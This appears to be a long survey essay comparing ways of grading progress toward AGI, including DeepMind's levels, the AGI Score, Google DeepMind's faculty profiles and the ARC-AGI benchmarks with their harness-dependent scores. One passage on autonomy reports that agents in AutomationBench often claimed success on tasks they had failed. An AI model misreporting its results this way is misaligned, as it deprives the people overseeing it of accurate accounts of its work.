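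Outsiders still use the old grade. An undated document by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI because they remain below the median skilled human in most domains. That reason is now doubtful for short, well-specified work, since GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons. But no model met the standard for an employee on Epoch AI's whole tasks. Whether the best systems have reached Competent AGI therefore depends on which kind of task is used to grade them.

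In July 2024 OpenAI believed it was approaching the second of its five stages, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in OODA Loop (2024). Its recent statements about AGI use other terms. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's targets for an automated AI researcher would fit the innovator stage, but they are separate goals.

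Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in late November, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each step up. Such a rule needs steps that outsiders can check. "AI that can aid in invention" would be too vague, because companies could disagree for years about whether a model had reached it.

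Alibaba moved AGI from the future to the present within two months, mostly because Wu renamed a stage of the roadmap. In the September speech in Geopolitechs, Wu put AI at the second stage, autonomous action, and described AGI as inevitable but still to come. In November, Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, reported a new version in which the second stage was called AGI and the industry was entering it. The labels are more confusing still because TechNode had summarised the first stage of the September version as "general intelligence".

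### What counts as general?

The most serious criticism of Google DeepMind's levels is that no list of tasks settles what "general" means. Even under the simplest rule, that a system must reach a level on more than half the tasks, the result depends on which tasks are listed. Larch is at the Competent level on 58 of 100 tasks, so it counts as Competent AGI under this rule. Adding 40 programming tasks, 38 of which it does at the Competent level, would raise its share to 96 of 140, or 69 per cent. Adding instead 40 tasks that depend on remembering earlier work, only two of which it does at that level, would lower its share to 60 of 140, or 43 per cent, and it would no longer count as Competent AGI.

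Morris and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but chose not to propose a benchmark because the work is so complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. They also doubt that a fixed list could be complete, and would prefer a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They argue that if a system kept passing, any undiscovered failures would eventually be too unusual to matter in practice. This is a sensible answer to the worry about completeness, but until somebody builds the benchmark, nobody can grade a system with the precision of the grid's percentiles.

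Choosing the tasks also means choosing whose work matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) includes the levels among accounts of AGI that are only "purportedly" deflationary, meaning that they start out as neutral tools for measurement. The levels require tasks that people value, which supports the suspicion that they aren't neutral, since people value different things. Morris and colleagues want to count social and artistic value as well as economic value, but don't explain how to weigh them against each other.

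Another objection is that the grid makes generality a matter of yes or no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that it comes in degrees, and propose five grades above zero:

- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that need different mental abilities
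- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks

They give G.1 to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and G.2 to Waymo's self-driving cars. Both would sit in the narrow column of Google DeepMind's grid, although driving through a city takes a much wider range of skills than playing Go.

Morris and colleagues would probably agree with part of this. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and think physical skills would increase it. So in principle they already treat generality as a matter of degree, and only their grid reduces it to two columns.

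The five grades are an improvement for narrow systems, but they are less useful for the systems that people argue about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3, and distinguish them only on their other scales, for autonomy, effect on the environment and complexity of goals. G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of them, and deciding whether a system has reached G.4 again requires a list of all the domains.

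Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, criticises ladders for describing progress without measuring it, and offers formulas instead. Testers sort tasks into families and set a pass mark for each. Generality is the share of families in which the system's average quality reaches the pass mark, so a system that passes 13 of 20 families gets 0.65 before rescaling. Generality is one of ten scores, which Chojecki combines with a weighted geometric mean to penalise systems with uneven scores. If a system scores 0.9 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth, its ordinary average is 0.82, but its geometric mean with equal weights is 0.72.

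These rules would give Larch a definite answer. But somebody still has to choose the families, pass marks and weights. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so it isn't clear how well it would rank real systems.

### Do abilities arrive in order?

Morris and colleagues allow a system to be Superhuman at some tasks and Emerging at others, and they don't claim that each skill passes through the levels in order. In *Levels of AGI*, a short summary of the paper, Morris (2024) expects such unevenness to be characteristic of AGI systems. Morris and colleagues also warn that the order in which a system learns skills could affect safety. For example, an AI that learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns sound ethical reasoning may be dangerous. The overall level wouldn't reflect this danger, because it would be the same if the AI had learned the skills in the opposite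 order.

Morris and colleagues' expectations about autonomy have not held up as well. They thought that a full agent would probably not come before Exceptional AGI, but companies were selling agents by 2025, when even Wu said they mostly handled short, standardised tasks. Morris and colleagues could reply that these don't count, because a full agent on their scale has to know when to consult a human. Many agents would not meet that condition, judging by how often the models in AutomationBench reported success on tasks they had failed. People seem to give AI systems autonomy before the systems are reliable enough for it, so a planner can't assume that low performance will keep autonomy low.

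OpenAI's stages are the least strictly ordered. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts protein structures, so it arguably "can aid in invention", as the fourth stage requires. But it can't hold a conversation, which is the first stage. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it meant the stages for its own general-purpose models. Even so, under OpenAI's wording, one of those models could help with inventions while still being unreliable as an agent, which is the third stage.

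### The comparison with self-driving cars

In the first version of their abstract, Morris and colleagues hoped that their levels would be useful in the same way as the levels of autonomous driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the six driving levels defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers. At level 0 a human does all the driving. Levels 1 and 2 add assistance, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs no driver under any conditions.

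These levels mostly describe who is responsible for the driving. They don't rank cars by how well they drive, as Google DeepMind's percentiles would. A car could be at level 4 on a few quiet streets and still drive worse than an average person. The levels are more like Google DeepMind's separate autonomy scale, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also graded autonomy when they adapted the car levels to AI agents.

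The comparison also hides the problem of generality. All the cars do the same job, and they differ in breadth only in which roads and weather they can handle. Morris and colleagues note that even a level 5 car would count as narrow AI on their grid. All the driving levels therefore fit inside one of the grid's two columns, and they don't show how to compare a system that is good at law with one that is good at chemistry.

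Levels of driving automation are useful to regulators because each one sets a duty they can check, such as whether someone must watch the road. Autonomy levels for AI could work similarly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic reviews for an AI that automates a single task under supervision, and continuous monitoring with a way to override it for one that acts mostly alone. But autonomy is a weaker guide to risk in AI than in cars, because a chatbot that only gives advice could still help someone make a chemical weapon. Rules based on autonomy would therefore miss some of the most dangerous systems unless regulators also tested for specific dangerous skills.

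## Can an AI system be scored against human mental abilities?

No list of tasks can cover everything that people do, which is one reason Google DeepMind's levels are hard to apply. Psychologists have the same problem when they test people, and they usually solve it by measuring a few mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, that people use in many tasks. Two groups have taken this approach to AI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues add up points for ten abilities to get a single "AGI Score". Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose comparing AI with a large sample of people on ten faculties and keeping the ten results separate.

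### How the AGI Score works

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They identify those abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. The theory draws on more than a century of studies in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) summarises the resulting hierarchy, which has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

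A system can earn up to 10 points on the AGI Score for each of ten broad abilities, and it needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
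| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
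| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework is a list of tasks with suggested pass marks, so anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Many of the pass marks come from exams for people. For example, a system earns one of the two points for science if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and both if it is proficient in any two. Proficiency means the top grade in the Advanced Placement exams that American school students take. A 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, earns all three points for writing. Other points depend on AI benchmarks, such as a test of everyday physical common sense on which a system must score above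 85 per cent.

A model can pass an exam because its training data included the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want graders to check for memorisation, for instance by rewording the questions. They also limit outside help depending on the question, so graders turn off search tools for questions about common sense but allow them for questions about current affairs.

A score of 100 is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Few graduates could get the top grade today in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested. They don't give a score for a group of real adults, so it is unclear how far GPT-5's 57 is below an ordinary graduate's score. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing frameworks for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

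### Where the points came from

The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Ten of those points were for images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't process at all in these tests, and another 13 were for mathematics and reasoning. The scores for speed and for storing and retrieving memories didn't change. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed, 22 were in the three kinds of memory.

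GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so no later model can gain points there. The score measures how much of the human range a system still lacks, and doesn't count superhuman ability.

No model released in 2026 seems to have a published AGI Score. In August, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4, running in a harness that lets it act as an agent, to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory. That is plausible, but it is Todd's judgment rather than a measured result.

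In their essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) take the 57 per cent score to mean that AI is already about halfway to AGI, and expect most of the remaining progress to come from ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also co-authored the framework, gave a 50 per cent chance in a later note on the essay that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

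It is risky to read the score as "halfway" to AGI, because the points do not represent equal amounts of progress. GPT-5 gained seven points over GPT-4 in reasoning and none in memory storage, and the score does not indicate how hard the next point will be to gain. Khoja's threshold of 95 is better chosen, because a system that fails completely at one ability loses 10 points and cannot score above 90.

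### How averaging can hide a missing ability

Adding up the points is the same as taking the average (arithmetic mean) of ten percentages. A system that gets 100 per cent for nine abilities and 0 for storing memories therefore averages 90 per cent, even though it can't remember anything that happened yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and call the problem "amnesia". They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

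The geometric mean of the same system's scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. Neither mean describes the system well. A score of 90 makes it look nearly complete, and a score of 0 puts it level with a system that can't do anything. If its memory score improved from 0 to 10 per cent, the arithmetic mean would rise by only one point, to 91, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 79.

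Fourati avoids choosing between them by using a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati's "coherence" score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. It is 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5, far below their arithmetic means.

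Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, from scores whose ordinary average is 58 rather than 57. The geometric mean should be 0 because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth to keep the formula working. A floor of one billionth would have halved the result to about 8. The coherence score depends less on the floor because most of it comes from the more lenient averages.

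Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to its coherence score of 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. GPT-4's coherence score of 7 per cent is similarly close to its result on another hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

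Stricter averages also have the practical drawback of depending heavily on the lowest score. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30 per cent on memory storage. On the original profile, that change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. Even 1 per cent for storage would give a geometric mean of 39. Slightly more generous grading of a single memory test could therefore make a failure look like a major advance.

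No formula can recover what a total score leaves out, because how much a weakness matters depends on the work. Poor hearing hardly affects a system that checks contracts, but poor memory may make it useless. For most purposes, setting a minimum for each ability the work requires would be better.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total. Eight of their ten faculties are basic ones:

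- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties.

Testing has three steps. First, the system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Some should be easy for people and others hard, and they should come in several formats, since a system may do unusually well or badly on one format. Testers should keep the tasks private, or "held out", so that developers can't train a model on them. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.

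Next, a large, representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because many real situations require abilities that people fully develop only as adults, often through formal education.

Finally, testers work out what percentage of people in the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might be better than 95 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at learning. Each result should include an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because the same model can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

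Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical profiles. The first system is below the human median on at least one faculty, so it would probably struggle in some real situations. The second is above the median on all ten faculties, and the third is better than everyone in the sample on all ten. They don't label any profile "AGI", but they consider a system that lags behind people on any faculty unable to match the generality of human intelligence.

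Most people would fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true proportion must be higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A system with the second profile would therefore be more consistent than a typical adult, even if it was only slightly better than average at each faculty.

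Both frameworks list ten abilities, but the lists only partly overlap. The AGI Score, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a tenth of the score to mathematics and another tenth to reading and writing. Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, covers these skills within broader faculties. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, is worth only two points in the AGI Score, under reasoning. In Google DeepMind's framework, it would come under social cognition, one of the ten faculties. The AGI Score also includes speed, which Burnell and colleagues measure separately.

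The AGI Score has been more useful so far, since it has produced results for real models and identified a specific weakness in memory. But Google DeepMind's protocol would give numbers that are easier to interpret, such as "better than 20 per cent of adults at learning", whereas the meaning of "four points out of ten for working memory" is unclear.

### What the competition produced

Many of the tests that Google DeepMind's protocol needs didn't exist, so in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition to create them, with $200,000 in prizes, on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

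The results came out on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article, an opinion piece, also relays complaints from an online forum that another grand-prize entry was obviously AI-generated. The article doesn't establish this, and a test can be good even if an AI wrote it, but the complaints illustrate why independent checking matters.

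*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners for executive functions, gives a more detailed account. The winning entry, Turn Bench, consists of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. Claude Haiku, a small model, spent five days of game time on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this a "critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

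This is a clear example of poor planning, but it doesn't show where Haiku falls on a human scale. Only five people tried the games, and zxsimon reports that all five found the harder set quite trivial. A percentile requires a large, representative sample, which most entrants could not have afforded to recruit.

Google DeepMind has since released another test on Kaggle, the 544-prompt Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly (2026) announced in November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The test checks whether a model can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This addresses one source of uncertainty in the March framework, the randomness of a model's answers. Google DeepMind still does not appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of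 a real system.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists can infer a lot about a person from a short test because they know what else people with that score can usually do. The same score may mean something different for a machine. The most obvious reason is that the machine may have memorised the answers, and keeping the questions private largely solves that problem. A harder problem is that the groupings of abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory come from differences among people, and a machine's abilities might not group in the same way.

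A person repeating a list of words has to hold it in mind, but a language model can refer back to the text. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, even though GPT-5 is much better at handling long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this improvement appears in the reading score instead. The working memory task measures an important difference between people, but it did not distinguish between two very different models.

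GPT-4 also got no points for working with letters, such as counting the r's in "raspberry". An adult who couldn't do that would probably struggle to read or write at all, yet GPT-4 got full marks for writing. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they can't easily distinguish individual letters. The low score reflects this more than how well GPT-4 uses language.

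Both frameworks offer a partial answer by judging what a system can do rather than how it does it. If a model reliably answers questions about a list, it doesn't matter whether it "remembers" the list as a person would. *A Definition of AGI* also cites research showing that models' scores on different tests correlate strongly with the computing power used in their initial training. This suggests that AI abilities have something in common, but it doesn't show that the ten human groupings are the right ones, because a larger model could be better at almost everything.

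Scores on tests written especially for AI can also be hard to interpret. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, excluded any question that leading models could already answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, according to a University of Sydney article (2026). That low score partly reflects how the questions were selected. Comparing models with a representative sample of people would make such scores easier to interpret.

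Above all, the scores need to predict something outside the test. Decades of research link various tests to people's professional success, zxsimon notes, but there is little equivalent evidence for language models. A model's score also depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, so a low score may result from poor prompting. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to real work, and that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual job. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a paper from August 2026, addresses the relationship between faculties and work.

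If low planning scores turned out to predict failed projects across many models, employers could use the scores to decide which work to delegate. For now, a profile can suggest where a system might fail, but it is less useful for proving that the system will succeed.

### When tools cover for a weakness

A model can compensate for poor memory by keeping notes, and it can look up facts it would otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Their main example is giving a model huge amounts of text to read each time it works, because it can't store what it learned before. They consider this expensive and inefficient, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. Search tools help a model find documents, but they don't let it learn from experience.

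One objection is that people use tools too. Accountants keep a file on each client, and nobody takes this as a sign of poor memory. An employer cares whether an AI follows last week's instructions, and has little reason to care whether the AI stored them in the model or in a file. This is one argument for testing the whole system, including its tools, as Burnell and colleagues prefer.

In practice, the two positions are closer than they seem. The AGI Score's memory tasks mostly check behaviour, such as whether a system can recall yesterday's conversation or keep applying a correction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be an added module, although they mean one that keeps adjusting the model itself. If a system with a notebook consistently passed the same tasks over several months, a score of zero for memory would be hard to justify.

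Testers need to report which tools a system had, because tools can greatly affect its score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments, but only with a special test setup. Publishing results with and without such help would show buyers how much of the performance depends on a setup they may not have.

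Notes are least likely to make up for poor memory when nothing prompts the system to check them. Suppose a client says in March never to phone before noon, and in May someone asks the AI to arrange a call "as soon as possible". A good assistant would remember the instruction, but an AI with perfect notes would get it wrong unless it searched them. Including the question "What did the client say about phone calls?" in a test would not reveal this problem, because the question itself prompts the AI to search.

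## Can a test of learning new skills show how near AGI is?

Learning is one of the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework, but François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks a test of intelligence should measure little else. He made this argument in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and published a set of puzzles with it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, has since extended the puzzles into a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI.

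### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet observed that developers with enough practice data can make a system superhuman at Go without making it better at anything else. A high score on a familiar task therefore doesn't show how the system would cope with an unfamiliar one. Chollet concluded that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that its existing skills are a poor guide to its intelligence.

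Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten million practice hands and the other after 50. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, unless it already knew similar games. A fair comparison therefore needs tasks that are new to every test-taker and require only knowledge they all already have.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI on this view as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems it was not designed or trained for. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) sets a more exact standard, the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Larch, the hypothetical office system, would do badly under this definition, mainly because it failed to learn a new procedure from a colleague. Its 94 successes at desk tasks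 would count for little.

### Three generations of puzzles

Each puzzle in the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. The puzzles require only knowledge that children normally have by the age of four, for example that objects persist and that a shape has an inside.

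Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. The winning program in a 2020 competition scored about 20 per cent, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a breakthrough in December 2024 by OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. Until developers found this different method, ARC-AGI-1 had stayed hard for language models that were improving on many other benchmarks. That is the best evidence that the series can detect something other tests miss.

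ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps, so people took about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. That December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent.

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

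In a game labelled cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to realise that the aim is to reproduce a small picture in the top left corner. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it. Claude Opus 4.7 identified what both keys did within six moves, but it never connected them with the picture and scored zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that this was the most common pattern, in which the models identified what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule for winning.

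Models also draw the wrong lessons from success. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrong about what clicking did. The mistake didn't matter until the second level, and Opus never recovered from it.

### What counts as a human score

To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each candidate game, with one attempt and no instructions, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's number of actions, but one lucky early choice could then set an unreasonable standard, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

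An AI's score for completing a level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes three times as many gets 11 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a small bonus for beating the baseline can make up for a weaker level elsewhere in the game.

A system could therefore score 25 per cent in total either by finishing every game with twice as many actions as the baseline, or by playing a quarter of the games perfectly and scoring zero on the rest. Squaring also makes progress look more sudden, because a system that is slowly becoming more efficient gains few points until it is close to the human level.

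The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished each one, although most people didn't. In the results for the 25 public games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on these games. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder.

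People who gave up on a level don't affect its median either, so a score of 100 per cent means finishing every level of every game about as efficiently as the typical person who finished that level. Like a perfect AGI Score, this is a much higher standard than an average adult's performance.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

The table gives official scores on the private games for two kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for every model. The "provider adapter" uses memory features that the model's developer built.

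| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1%* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

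\* Probably with the adapter.

The July record comes from *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both by ARC Prize. The standard scores for October and November come from Faisal, a secondary report. ARC Prize's list of results gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. That score matches the adapter result for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two marked scores are very likely adapter results too.

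The most widely repeated comparison sets 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 against 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but it takes one figure from each column. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the like-for-like comparison is 7.8 with 62.7 per cent. That is still an eightfold rise in two months.

### Why one model has two scores

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. Part of the reason was the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of past moves and the brief notes attached to them. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. So the model had to work out much of the game again on every turn.

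OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 kept its reasoning between moves and summarised a long history instead of losing the start of it. Its score on ARC-AGI-3's public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the higher score with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. But Opus 5's official score is for the private games, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better.

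The foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at a few public games. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the score was 0 with or without the harness. The researchers' understanding of the games they had seen did not carry over to the other game, and the benchmark is meant to measure the AI's ability to learn rather than the researchers' ability.

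According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to OpenAI by excluding harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. The foundation now publishes scores for both the standard harness and the provider adapter. The standard harness runs all models under the same conditions, and each has to select what to write down for later. With the adapter, a model can use the memory features its developer designed for it, much as it would in a commercial product.

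Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are therefore accurate, but they measure different systems. The choice of harness also mattered much more than how long the model reasoned. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, compared with its best result of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less. The ranking of models depends on the harness as well. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter.

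The adapter score seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness as well. This is reasonable, since knowing what to write down is a useful skill, but it means the standard harness tests note-taking as well as learning.

A custom harness can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an openly available Qwen model that scored 75.56 per cent on a competition leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested guesses about each game in short bursts and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. Frieder also compressed the model and gave some versions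 extra training, and attributes the result to many such choices together. Under Chollet's rule this is a system built for the test, so its score is better evidence of good engineering than of how close the Qwen model is to AGI.

### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, the foundation expected AI to remain less efficient than humans even after it could finish the games, needing far more trial and error. This was wrong for GPT-6 Astra. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

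ARC Prize describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in the best models. Once a model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra developed a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. Opus 4.7 failed in nearly the opposite way in the spring, when it had identified what the keys did but had no rule connecting them to the goal.

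By the benchmark's measure, Astra learned these games more efficiently than people. But the benchmark counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra was also much more expensive than the human testers. Its run at maximum reasoning cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 a game, whereas the foundation paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing. The score also leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice that went into training the model. Human testers bring a lifetime of experience, so there is no obvious way to make that comparison fair, but the question was central to Chollet's original argument.

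### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for about five years. Models passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after a little over a year, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 after less than six months. In July, when the ARC-AGI-3 record was 7.8 per cent, Alberto suggested in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the benchmark at the end of the year if the trend continued. The adapter scores reached saturation sooner, but with the standard harness the benchmark still separates the leading models.

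The simplest explanation is that models became much better at learning unfamiliar things, but they may also have become familiar with this kind of test. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the training data probably contained many ARC puzzles. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

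ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder because its private games deliberately differ from the public ones. A developer could still generate thousands of similar games for training. The evidence of contamination comes from the older benchmarks, so it is a reason to be cautious about Astra's score, not to dismiss it.

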